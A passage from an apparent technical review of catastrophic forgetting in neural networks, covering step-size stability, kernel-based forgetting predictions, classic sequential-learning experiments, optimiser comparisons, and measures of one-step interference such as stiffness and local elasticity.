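|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 5, −5 | 1 | −1 |
| A, then B | 1, −1.8 | −0.44 | −1 |
| B, then A | 1.8, −1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| A and B in one batch | 1, −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

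To separate two similar inputs with opposite targets, the offline learner uses large coefficients that mostly cancel. The online learner gives the first example a modest coefficient because it hasn't seen the second yet, and the second update then overrides much of the first. The final output is correct for whichever example came last. After training on A and then B, the effective target of A is −0.44, meaning that an offline learner would have reached the same weights if A had been mislabelled as −0.44.

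In the last row, a single step uses the sum of both examples' gradients. Li and Hiratani's formula for batches also removes the kernel values between examples in the same batch, since each example's gradient is computed before the other's correction is applied. The step favours neither example, but it leaves both outputs far from their targets.

### The largest stable step size

With consistent targets, an update of the right size lowers the average error over all inputs, but one that is too large raises it. Valeyre (2026) calculates the step size at this boundary in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*. The model is a linear unit with N weights that sees a new random input with Gaussian entries at every step. A second unit with fixed weights, called the teacher, supplies the target, sometimes with added noise. Engineers derived the same stability condition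 in the 1980s for an adaptive filter with the same update rule.

The simplest case has isotropic inputs, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, here with variance 1. Without noise, an update with step size η multiplies the average squared error over all possible inputs by

1 − 2η + η²(N + 2)

on average. The term 2η is the benefit of moving towards the teacher's weights. The last term is the harm from the parts of the step that have nothing to do with the remaining error, and which change the outputs for other inputs in arbitrary ways. The benefit grows in proportion to the step size and the harm in proportion to its square, so the harm dominates once η exceeds 2/(N + 2).

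Valeyre gives the same limit as 1/(N + 2) because the paper takes the gradient of the squared error rather than half the squared error. This puts an extra factor of 2 in every update, so the paper's step size is half of η.

In both conventions, the limit is about twice the step size that fully corrects the error on the current example. For an input x, a full correction requires η = 1/‖x‖², and the squared length of an input averages N. At twice that step size, the error on the current example changes sign but does not shrink. When every entry of the input is +1 or −1, every input has squared length N and the limit is exactly twice a full correction. Gaussian inputs vary in length, and a fixed step size overcorrects the long ones, which lowers the limit slightly. The error falls fastest at half the limit, which is close to a full correction. With Gaussian inputs, each update at that step size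 removes a fraction 1/(N + 2) of the error.

The factor of two also holds beyond linear units. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) study smooth convex losses for which one setting of the weights minimizes the loss on every example. They prove that, for any constant step size below 2/β, the average loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The constant β bounds how fast the gradient can change with the weights, and for a linear unit it is the largest squared length of an input.

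Real inputs are rarely isotropic. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to be bright or dark together, so a few directions account for most of the variation. Valeyre shows that the step-size limit for such inputs depends on the effective rank R, the sum of the variances in all directions divided by the largest one. In the paper's convention, the limit lies between 1/(R + 2) and 1/R, in units of 1 over the largest variance.

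In one example with ten inputs of decreasing variance, the effective rank was 3.85 and the step-size limit was about 0.19, more than twice the limit of 0.083 for ten inputs of equal variance. If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the limit stays near 0.306 for any number of inputs above a hundred. So having many weights does not by itself force small steps. But the unit learns slowly along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and the limit prevents using larger steps to speed this up.

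### Batches and the noise floor

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples cancels some of the side effects, which allows larger steps. For isotropic inputs, Valeyre finds a step-size limit of B/(N + B + 1). The table gives this limit for 100 weights, in the paper's convention. It also gives the share of the squared error that an update removes, divided by B, at the step size that reduces the error fastest.

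| Batch size | Largest stable step size | Error removed per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.98% |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.90% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.908 | 0.09% |

For small batches, the limit grows almost in proportion to the batch size, which agrees with a rule of thumb for training large networks. It levels off once the batch size exceeds the effective rank, because the average gradient is then close to the gradient over all inputs. In this model, single-example updates make the best use of each example, though they need the most updates.

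Noise in the targets adds an error that further training cannot remove. For isotropic inputs with variance 1, and with s for the step size in Valeyre's convention, the extra prediction error settles at

noise variance × sN / (1 − s(N + 2))

With 100 weights and the fastest step size, the fraction is 0.98, so the total squared error is almost twice what the noise alone would cause. At a tenth of the largest stable step size, the fraction is 0.11. The fraction grows without bound as the step size approaches that limit. For small steps, the squared error of each weight settles at about s times the noise variance, so halving the step size halves this error but slows learning.

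Schliserman and Koren's bound has a similar noise term, which does not vanish with more steps unless the step size also falls. Valeyre's exact values depend on using each example only once. A network that revisits a finite training set can also fit the noise in it, which this model does not describe.

### Predicting the forgetting of a whole task

When a model trains on a new task until it converges, the individual steps no longer matter. If the kernel is constant and training uses plain gradient descent on the squared error, the final outputs depend only on the weights at the start and on the new examples. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use this to predict forgetting before training on the new task begins. Their formula for the change in the outputs on the old task A, caused by training on the new task B, is

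Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

The list r_B contains the residuals on the new task before training on it. K_BB holds the tangent kernel between pairs of new examples, and K_AB holds it between old and new ones. λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights away from their values after task A.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Near the weights learned on task A, a change δ in the weights changes the new-task outputs by J_B δ, where J_B lists the weight-gradients of those outputs.
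2. Training on task B then looks for the δ that minimises ½‖r_B + J_B δ‖² + ½λ‖δ‖². The solution is δ = −J_Bᵀ(K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B, because K_BB equals J_B J_Bᵀ.
3. The same δ changes the old-task outputs by J_A δ. Since J_A J_Bᵀ is K_AB, substituting the solution for δ gives the formula.

In the two-example sequence, after the first update on A, the error on B is 1.8, K_AB is 0.8 and K_BB is 1. The formula predicts a change of −1.44 in the output for A, which matches the actual fall from 1 to −0.44. With many new examples, the inverse of K_BB accounts for their effects on one another. The inverse uses the whole kernel matrix rather than a triangle of it, because the order of examples within the new task no longer matters after training to convergence.

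Hidekel and Raviv tested the prediction on small networks that learned handwritten digits, and then pictures of objects, a few classes at a time. The cosine between the predicted and actual changes in the old-task outputs was above 0.99. When they trained only a linear output layer on top of large pretrained image networks, the cosine differed from 1 by as little as one part in a million. The formula is an algebraic identity in that setting, so the agreement confirms the calculation but is not evidence about how deep networks learn. The result for the small networks is better evidence because all their layers could change.

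A prediction with a high cosine has the right direction but may still have the wrong size. Hidekel and Raviv used the overall magnitude of K_AB as a simple forecast of size. Its rank correlation with actual forgetting was 0.88 across pairs of digit tasks, but only 0.36 on the object pictures, where a convolutional network departed further from the constant-kernel assumption.

The formula also indicates which outputs will change together. The old task's own kernel, K_AA, can be broken down into eigenmodes, which are patterns of joint change in the outputs. Forgetting was concentrated in very few of them, with one to six modes accounting for 50 to 90% of the squared change. Any change might be concentrated this way, because a typical kernel has a few strong modes and many weak ones. To test this, Hidekel and Raviv kept the kernels from the digit experiment and replaced the real residuals with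 random ones of the same total size.

| Quantity, in a space of 500 outputs | Modes needed for 50% | Modes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in old-task outputs | 1 | 4 |
| Strength of the old-task kernel itself | 6 | 47 |
| Predicted change with random residuals | 52 | 217 |

Random residuals spread the change over many modes, so the concentration comes from how the real errors on the new task line up with the old task, not from the kernel alone. In this experiment, they probably line up because the new examples all change the outputs in much the same way. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 gives low outputs for 5 to 9, and every new example pushes those outputs up and the old ones down. After such training, the network classified every old-digit test image as one of the new digits.

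Doan and colleagues had already derived a closely related expression in 2021 and used it to bound total forgetting by how well the tasks align. Hidekel and Raviv do not present their derivation as new, but they add the direction of the change, the small number of modes that account for it, and a rule for how that number grows. If only a linear output layer learns, the number of modes is roughly the number of outputs times the number of dominant patterns in the frozen features, which they measured at between one and five.

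### When the features change during training

All the exact results for sequences of steps or tasks assume a constant kernel. That assumption holds exactly for linear models and approximately for very wide networks whose hidden features barely change during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. But in Hidekel and Raviv's small networks, the ten or so directions most exposed to forgetting had rotated by an average of 26° for the digits and 34° for the object pictures after four more tasks.

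Theorems about nonlinear networks often have to assume very large widths to keep the networks in this regime. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn a series of tasks with almost no forgetting. The width it proves sufficient grows as the eighth power of the number of inputs and the fourth power of the number of tasks. With ten inputs and two tasks, that is 1.6 billion hidden units before any constant factors. A much narrower network may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

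Without the assumption, repeated tasks are no longer guaranteed to stop interfering eventually. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea that training moves the weights to the nearest solution to deep classifiers in which every layer learns. The weights that fit a task then form a curved set instead of a line or plane. Training that alternates between two tasks can get stuck where their sets come close without touching, even if the sets cross somewhere else. Schliserman and colleagues give an example with four weights and two tasks in which forgetting is catastrophic. They prove convergence only when training starts close enough to a joint solution and the network's outputs vary smoothly enough with its weights.

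Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, measured how much the change in features matters. For two tasks and the squared error, they show that forgetting of the first task grows at a rate of

−Σ Δ₁(t) K(t) Δ₂(t)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the targets minus the outputs on examples from the first and second task, and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the one-step rule for the loss, with a kernel K(t) that changes over time. It is exact at any degree of feature learning, but it can't serve as a forecast in the way that Hidekel and Raviv's formula does, because the future kernel depends on the training itself.

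Their experiments varied a setting, γ₀, that controls how much a network's features change during training, from almost not at all near 0 (the lazy regime) to substantially at 1. Residual networks, a common type of deep network, learned the ten classes in a standard set of small pictures, a few classes at a time. Forgetting stayed low as γ₀ rose from zero, then increased sharply beyond a threshold. Widening the network reduced forgetting only below the threshold. Longer training also takes a network out of the lazy regime, so the threshold may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less.

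Networks whose features stay nearly fixed learn each new task less well, so the average error over all tasks was lowest at a γ₀ of about 0.1. In ordinary training on all ten classes together, more feature learning was always better. The learning rate in these experiments rose with the square of γ₀, and Graldi and colleagues suggest that overly large steps may have contributed to the sharp increase in forgetting.

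The threshold also depends on the tasks. When Graldi and colleagues made the tasks more alike, the features changed less and forgetting set in at a higher γ₀. On a larger image dataset with 10 or 40 classes in each task, forgetting first rose with γ₀ and then fell. Extensive feature learning on the first task apparently produced features that were useful for the later ones, so from the second task onward the network hardly changed them and behaved almost like one with a constant kernel.

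## Experiments on learning one set of examples after another

The simplest test for forgetting is to train a network on one set of examples until it gets them all right, then train it on a second set while continuing to test it on the first. McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 addition experiment used this design, and most later experiments are variations on it.

### Addition facts

The network first learned 17 "ones" problems, which are all the sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a 1. It then learned 17 "twos" problems, the sums that include a 2. The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets.

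The network in Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, had 28 inputs, 50 hidden units and 24 outputs. Twelve inputs encoded each of the two digits, and the other four stood for the arithmetic operations. Each digit switched on three neighbouring inputs, so 3 and 4 shared two inputs, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none. This made related problems very similar. Each problem switched on seven inputs, and 1 + 7 and 2 + 7 shared six of them, although their answers differ.

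When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all. They then trained a network on the ones until every output was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. When they went on to train it on the twos alone, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by 15 passes. The network even got much worse at first on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were still part of the training.

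Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment five times, assigning each of the shared sums to only one set. The average number of correct answers on the 16 ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass and to 2.8 after five. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to any other number's, so the wrong answers were other numbers rather than imprecise versions of the right ones.

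### Word lists and recognition memory

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared a network with the volunteers in a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first adjectives gradually.

The network's input combined a pattern for the syllable with a context pattern that identified the list, so the network could give a different answer for each list. It learned both lists when they were mixed together. When it was trained on one list after the other, it got almost nothing right on the first list at a stage of training where people still got about half right. Its wrong answers resembled the adjectives from the second list. McCloskey and Cohen could not solve the problem by changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate,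 the target values or the length of training on the first list, or by freezing some of the weights.

A context pattern only partly separates the lists. Suppose the syllable and the context each switch on four input units, and the two contexts share none. The input patterns for "dax" in the two lists then have a dot product of 4, while each pattern's dot product with itself is 8. In a linear unit, a step that corrects the new answer therefore changes the old answer half as much.

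Ratcliff tested encoder networks, which learn to reproduce each input as their output. After a single round of training on new items, the networks had substantially forgotten well-learned ones, and extra hidden units did not help. The larger networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, but they still forgot much of the grouped material.

Ratcliff also found that as the networks learned, their ability to tell studied items from new ones declined or went up and down, whereas people get better at this with learning. This is probably because an encoder gradually learns to copy any input, including inputs it has never seen. Training on the studied items would then also lower the error on new ones, and this transfer would make the two harder to tell apart.

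### Why blocked order does the damage

In both of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, the same kind of network learned all the material when the examples were mixed, but forgot the first set when trained on one set after the other. Since the network could learn both sets, the order of training rather than a shortage of units or weights caused the forgetting.

Every step obeys the same rule in either order. For a network with one output, a run of small steps on the examples x₁, x₂ and so on changes the output for an old example x′ by approximately

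Δf(x′) ≈ −η Σ r_t K_t(x′, x_t)

where r_t is the residual on the example used at step t, and K_t is the tangent kernel at that moment. The residual on the old example does not appear in this sum unless training returns to that example. In mixed training it regularly does, and each return adds the term −η r(x′) K(x′, x′). This term pushes the output back towards its target, and pushes harder the further the output has drifted. In blocked training, no term responds to the drift.

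As in the two-weight unit, the two schedules settle at different weights. Mixed training keeps changing the weights until they fit both sets, whereas blocked training stops once they fit the second. In Li and Hiratani's terms, the second block changes the effective targets of the old examples, and no later step changes them back.

These experiments control the order of training, so they can show that order matters, but they can't identify which steps caused the forgetting, because a test after a full pass through the twos measures only the combined effect of all the problems in it. Hetherington and Seidenberg came closer to isolating the effect of one example, using a larger network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. They trained it 20 times on the word "pint" alone and tested "tint" after each trial. The error on "tint" rose, and only the training on "pint" could have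 caused this. Two training trials on "tint" then brought its error below the original level, though they presumably raised the error on "pint".

Partial mixing can also avoid the damage. In another of Hetherington and Seidenberg's simulations, new addition problems came in gradually while old ones faded out. The network still got 91% of the ones problems right after a final stage of 35 passes, or 2,730 training trials, on other problems. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that children learn arithmetic in a similar way, with old problems mixed in among the new, so strict blocks were a poor model of human learning. They accepted that this objection is weaker against Ratcliff's results, because experiments on recognition memory do present items in strict sequence.

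### Retention and relearning

All the accuracy figures so far measure retention, which is performance on the first task after training on the second. Another measure, relearning, compares how long the network takes to master the first task again with how long it took originally. A network can score zero on retention and still relearn quickly if its weights keep some of what it learned.

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested this by training a network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of the ones and a new set of threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, but the threes improved about as fast over the first five passes. The ones showed an advantage only over a longer period of about 25 passes. That advantage was statistically clear, and the two sets were equally easy for a fresh network, so the network had kept something from its earlier training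 on the ones, though less than the quick recovery suggests.

In *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, Ashley (2020) repeated the basic design with a more modern network, plain gradient descent and single-example updates. The network had 100 hidden ReLU units and learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. Each phase ended once the running accuracy had stayed above 90% for five steps, and no image appeared twice. The table gives averages over 500 runs.

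| Phase | Steps needed | Accuracy on 1s and 2s afterwards | Accuracy on 3s and 4s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 2s | 117 | 96% | 0% |
| 3s and 4s | 123 | 8% | 97% |
| 1s and 2s again | 49 | 96% | 24% |
| 3s and 4s again | 35 | 49% | 96% |

About 120 single-example updates reduced accuracy on the first pair from 96% to 8%, but relearning that pair took less than half as many steps as learning it the first time. When Ashley repeated the cycle, the number of steps needed to learn the 1s and 2s kept falling, from 117 in the first round to 21 in the fourth.

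Much of the forgetting probably happened in the output layer. Because ReLU activities are never negative, a step on a picture of a 3 lowers the outputs for "1" and "2" on every picture that shares an active hidden unit with it. Many such steps could suppress both labels while leaving most of what distinguishes a 1 from a 2 intact.

When all four digits were mixed together, the network exceeded 90% on both pairs, but it took 1,041 steps. Ashley suggests that forgetting may let a network use its capacity more efficiently. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a network that sees only two digits at a time can ignore the other two labels. It also did badly, after each phase in the table, on the pair it had not just seen.

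Relearning isn't always fast. French's review mentions later studies in which networks forgot more thoroughly than Hetherington and Seidenberg had found. It also describes a similar case in rats that learned the delay after which pressing a lever brought food. Rats that learned a 40-second delay and then an 8-second one took as long to switch back to 40 seconds as they had taken to learn the 8-second delay. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

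### Activation overlap

Since French blamed forgetting on overlapping patterns of hidden activity, he proposed in 1991 to measure it by the amount of overlap. For each hidden unit, his measure takes the smaller of its two activities, then averages over the units. Suppose four hidden units have these activities for two inputs:

| Hidden unit | Input A | Input B | Smaller value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
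| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

French's overlap is the average of the smaller values, 0.3. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) averages the products instead, which gives 0.25. The sum of the products, 1.0, is the dot product h(A)·h(B) that appears in the tangent kernel.

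The overlap is computed without the residuals, so it is the same whether a step on A improves the network's output on B, worsens it, or leaves it unchanged because A has no error left.

Overlap also leaves out the kernel's other factor, backward sensitivity. For example, if A and B train different outputs, a step on A doesn't change B's output weights, no matter how similar their hidden activity is.

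### Four optimisers and four measures

Ashley and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with three other optimisers. Momentum steps along a running average of past gradients, RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, and Adam does both. A running average might protect the old task, because the old gradients still influence the first steps on the new one, but it could also speed up the move towards weights that suit only the new task.

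The table gives their results for the handwritten digits, with the same four phases as before. The relearning score is the length of the first phase divided by the length of the third, averaged over runs, so higher is better.

| Optimiser | Retention | Steps to learn 1s and 2s | Steps to relearn them | Relearning score | Overlap rank (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 8% | 106 | 52 | 3.43 | joint 1 |
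| Momentum | 2% | 136 | 155 | 1.18 | joint 1 |
| RMSProp | 26% | 60 | 49 | 1.80 | 3 |
| Adam | 2% | 83 | 136 | 0.67 | 4 |

RMSProp was best at retention and plain gradient descent at relearning, partly because relearning is scored relative to the first learning phase. RMSProp relearned the digits in slightly fewer steps than plain gradient descent, but it had also learned them much faster the first time, which left less room for improvement. Averaging the ratios can also mislead, because a few runs with very short relearning phases can raise the average. Momentum therefore scores above 1 even though its relearning phase was longer on average than its first phase.

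RMSProp had the second-highest overlap but the best retention, while momentum tied for the lowest overlap and had very poor retention. Ashley and colleagues conclude that overlap alone cannot explain forgetting. In their version of the measure, doubling every activity quadruples the overlap, so a high value may mean only that an optimiser produces larger activities.

The ranking also changed with the task. On small pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.1% for every optimiser, and relearning took more steps on average than learning had. Plain gradient descent took 58 steps to learn and 76 to relearn, while Adam took 60 and 153. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the network estimates how many steps remain. This test had no separate tasks, so Ashley and colleagues measured how much an update at one state changed the loss at others.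 Adam and momentum did best by that measure, and plain gradient descent did worst.

Across all the tests, plain gradient descent ranked in the top two most often and Adam did poorly, so Ashley and colleagues recommend plain gradient descent where forgetting is a concern. They also recommend reporting both retention and relearning. But the networks had only one or two hidden layers, and each optimiser used the step size that finished the tasks fastest. Since step size had a large effect on both measures, the ranking might differ at step sizes chosen to limit forgetting. Ratcliff had also tried momentum and found only small differences.

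### How similar the tasks are

Evron and colleagues showed that when a model sees each of two linear tasks once, forgetting is worst when the angle between the tasks is 45°. This follows from the one-step formula, because the damage to the output on an old example depends on both its similarity to the new example and the size of the error on the new one.

Suppose a linear unit with zero weights already gives the right output, 0, for the input (1, 0). The new example has the input (cos θ, sin θ), at an angle θ to the old one, and the target sin θ. The weights (0, 1) fit both examples. The error on the new example has size sin θ, and the dot product of the two inputs is cos θ. A gradient step that fully corrects the new example therefore leaves an error of sin θ × cos θ on the old one.

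| Angle between inputs | Error on new example | Similarity of inputs | Resulting error on old example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the angle is small, the unit already gets the new example almost right and needs little correction. A large angle leads to a big correction, but one that hardly affects the old example. In the addition experiment, by contrast, the ones and twos problems had very similar inputs but different answers, so neither the correction nor its effect on the old examples was small.

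In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found the same pattern in deep image classifiers, with forgetting worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. They also found that the layers nearest the output changed most. Restoring those layers to their state before the second task brought back much of the accuracy on the first, whereas restoring the early layers helped little. This is stronger evidence that the later layers were responsible for the forgetting than how far they moved, because a large change in the weights need not affect the outputs.

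Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation based on hidden units. They studied small "student" networks that learn to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. If the second teacher is moderately similar to the first, the student tends to reuse the hidden units it trained on the first task, and changes them in the process. If the second teacher is very different, the student uses other units and leaves the old ones largely unchanged. If the teachers are nearly identical, the student reuses the old units but hardly needs to change them.

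### Width and pretraining

The early experiments gave no sign that a wider network forgets less. Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, and Ratcliff's larger networks still forgot well-learned items. In 2025, Graldi and colleagues found that extra width helps only while a network's features change little during training, which may explain the early results. The addition network's features may well have changed more than that, since its learning rate was 0.25, about seven times the value that a standard guide of the time recommended for a network with 28 inputs.

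Pretraining appears to help more. French's review describes experiments in which McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, then trained it on further items in sequence. Catastrophic interference disappeared because the sample was enough for the network to learn the domain's regularities, so the new items closely resembled what it had already learned. In terms of the one-step formula, the residuals on the new items start small, and corrections that follow the shared regularities are likely to suit the old items too.

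Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found a similar result in larger networks. Pretrained models forgot much less than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. McRae and Hetherington's explanation implies that the benefit depends on new material following the same regularities as the old. Pretraining would do little for items like Ratcliff's random patterns, which have no regularities to learn.

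## Measuring one-step effects in trained networks

Experiments on sequences of tasks measure the combined effect of many steps. To isolate a single step, researchers train a network to some point, save its weights, and work out how one update on one example would change the network's outputs or losses on other examples. They have done this mostly for image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents.

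### Taking the step or comparing gradients

The direct method is to record the losses on other examples, take one step on the training example, record the losses again and restore the original weights. The alternative is to predict the change in loss from gradient alignment, the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients, without changing the weights.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for taking the step rather than computing gradient alignment, because it takes less computation and is more accurate. Re-evaluating an example requires only a forward pass, which computes the output from the input. Gradient alignment also requires a backward pass to get the gradient and an inner product over all the weights.

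The direct method takes less computation than gradient alignment when one update is checked against many examples, but not necessarily when every pair in a set is compared. With 1,000 examples, the direct method takes 1,000 separate steps and about a million forward passes. Gradient alignment takes 1,000 gradients and about half a million inner products, but storing the gradients requires a billion numbers if the network has a million weights. The average alignment can be computed from the average gradient alone, because the squared length of that gradient equals the average inner product over all pairs, counting each example paired with itself.

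Gradient alignment is less accurate than taking the step and measuring the change in loss, because it ignores curvature. In the two-unit network, the step on A raised the loss on B by 0.050 when B's target was 2, and gradient alignment predicts 0.048. With a step size of 0.5, the actual rise is 0.27 and the prediction is 0.24. Taking the step also captures the effect of an optimiser such as Adam. However, the measured change holds only for the step size used, and with a very small step it can be lost to rounding error.

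Measurement is harder in reinforcement learning because the targets are partly random. The expected squared error on a state is the square of the average error plus the variance of the target. Liu and colleagues point out that the variance cancels in the difference between the expected squared errors before and after the step, provided the step does not change the targets. The cancellation is exact if the targets come from a target network, which is a frozen copy of the network.

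One measure of interference averages the change in squared error over a sample of an agent's stored experience and counts a negative average as zero. Because it measures net harm, it can miss large effects on individual examples. An update that raises the error on one state and lowers it by the same amount on another counts as causing no interference.

### Which examples help each other

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, used gradient alignment to find out which examples help each other. They call a network stiff between two examples if a small step on one lowers the loss on both. With g₁ and g₂ as the two loss gradients, they define two versions:

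- sign stiffness: the average of sign(g₁·g₂)
- cosine stiffness: the average of g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Both versions of stiffness lie between −1 and 1. If 80% of pairs have a positive inner product and 20% a negative one, the sign stiffness is 0.6, however weak the alignment is within each pair. The cosine version also depends on how closely the gradients line up. Neither version depends on the lengths of the gradients, so they don't measure how much the loss would change.

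Fort and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, a task of judging how two sentences are logically related. At several points in training, they froze the weights and compared gradients on a fixed sample, typically about 500 pictures, or 3,000 for the photographs in 100 classes.

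For a convolutional network on the clothing pictures, a step on one picture at the start of training helped other pictures of the same class but had no consistent effect on other classes. As training went on, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose. Once the network began to overfit, both fell towards zero. The results were much the same whether the pair was two training pictures, two held-out pictures, or one of each.

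An average stiffness of zero can mean either that the gradients are nearly orthogonal, so a step on one example barely changes the loss on others, or that the step's helpful and harmful effects cancel out. Fort and colleagues suggest that an overfitting network has to learn increasingly specific features, so reducing the loss on one example no longer reliably reduces it on others.

The 100 classes of photographs are also sorted into groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of tree. A residual network trained only on the 100 class labels reached about 60% test accuracy. Stiffness was highest within a class, but it was also noticeably higher than usual between classes in the same group. Fort and colleagues found a weaker pattern of this kind when they grouped the classes into living and non-living things. The network had therefore learned some features that related classes share,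 although its labels didn't indicate which classes were related.

To see how far a step's influence reaches, they compared pairs of pictures from the same class at different distances, defined as 1 minus the cosine between the two inputs. Stiffness fell with distance. They fitted a straight line to the data and called the distance at which it reached zero the dynamical critical length. This length shrank during training. It was also shorter for networks trained with a larger learning rate, even at the same training loss, though these networks were about as accurate.

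### When a step on one class harms another

In the language task, stiffness between classes started out negative and rose towards zero. The softmax may be part of the reason. If a classifier initially gives each of C labels a probability of 1/C, the residuals of two examples with different labels have a cosine of −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for the three labels of MNLI, −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for a hundred. In the output layer, leaving biases aside, the cosine between the two gradients is this number times the cosine between the hidden activities. With few labels, the output-layer part of a step on one class therefore noticeably raises the loss on the others at first. The layers below can offset this if the classes share useful features such as edges.

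Similar-looking classes have similar hidden activities, so a step on one should interfere most with the others. In Ren and Sutherland's digit network, for example, a step on a 4 raised the probability of "4" on similar-looking 9s. After many updates, the average probability of "9" on pictures of 4s was visibly higher than that of most other wrong labels. The pairs 3 and 5, and 5 and 8, showed the same pattern.

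Ren and Sutherland attribute these raised probabilities to the accumulated effect of the updates. The one-step result is more direct evidence for this than the averages. The averages alone cannot establish it, because any classifier that is unsure about some pictures tends to confuse digits that look alike.

### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured changes in the output instead of the loss. Their relative similarity divides the change at another input by the change at the training input:

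S(x, x′) = |f(x′) after − f(x′) before| / |f(x) after − f(x) before|

A classifier is locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls gradually as the inputs become less alike. The ratio ignores the sign of the change, so it measures how much an update changes the output on another input, but not whether the change helps (transfer) or hurts (interference).

He and Su compared ReLU networks with linear networks of the same size. The data were points on artificial curves and surfaces, and the distance between two points was the length of the shortest path along the shape. The correlation between distance and relative similarity was −0.97 with ReLU and −0.48 without it for one shape, and −0.92 and −0.14 for another.

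The reason follows from the kernel. In a linear model with a bias, the ratio is

(x·x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

apart from its sign. This can grow with distance. With one input, a step at x = 1 moves the output at x′ = 10 by 5.5 times as much as the output at x. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and random weights, He and Su show that the ratio is approximately the same expression multiplied by the fraction of the units active at x that are also active at x′. Distant inputs tend to share fewer active units, which keeps the effect local.

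They then used the effect to sort pictures without labels. They trained a network to tell a mixture of 5s and 8s from a set of other digits, and recorded how much each step on a picture in the mixture changed the outputs for the rest of the mixture. Grouping the pictures by these changes separated the 5s from the 8s with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for grouping by pixels and 50% for guessing. For 5s and 9s, grouping by changes gave 89.3% and grouping by pixels gave 56.3%.

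However, the method was unreliable. Using 6s and 9s as the other digits, instead of 3s and 9s, lowered the result for 5s and 8s from 75.9% to 53.7%. On photographs, most results were between 50% and 60%. The best cases show that one-step effects can carry information about classes that the network has no labels for, but a general clustering method would have to be more consistent.

He and Su also tested a large pretrained image classifier. They took gradient steps on 50 pictures of tabby cats and found that predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than predictions for warplanes. But the average relative similarity was higher for the warplanes, at 6.6 compared with 4.4 for the tiger cats. This is probably because relative similarity divides by the change in the prediction for the training picture, so a few steps that barely change that prediction can dominate the average.

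The original ratio was defined for a single output, but classifiers have several. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that the obvious extensions to several outputs detected the difference between classes poorly. They replaced the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after the step. On three sets of photographs, this version was clearly larger within a class than between classes, and fairly steady over time.

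In regression, where the network predicts a number, Dan and colleagues used the original ratio and found that it rose rapidly early in training and then stayed high, so later steps had wider effects. In Fort and colleagues' classifiers, the reach of a step shrank instead. These results need not conflict, because harmful and helpful changes of the same size contribute equally to the ratio, whereas the critical length depends on how far the helpful effects outweigh the harmful ones.

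### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

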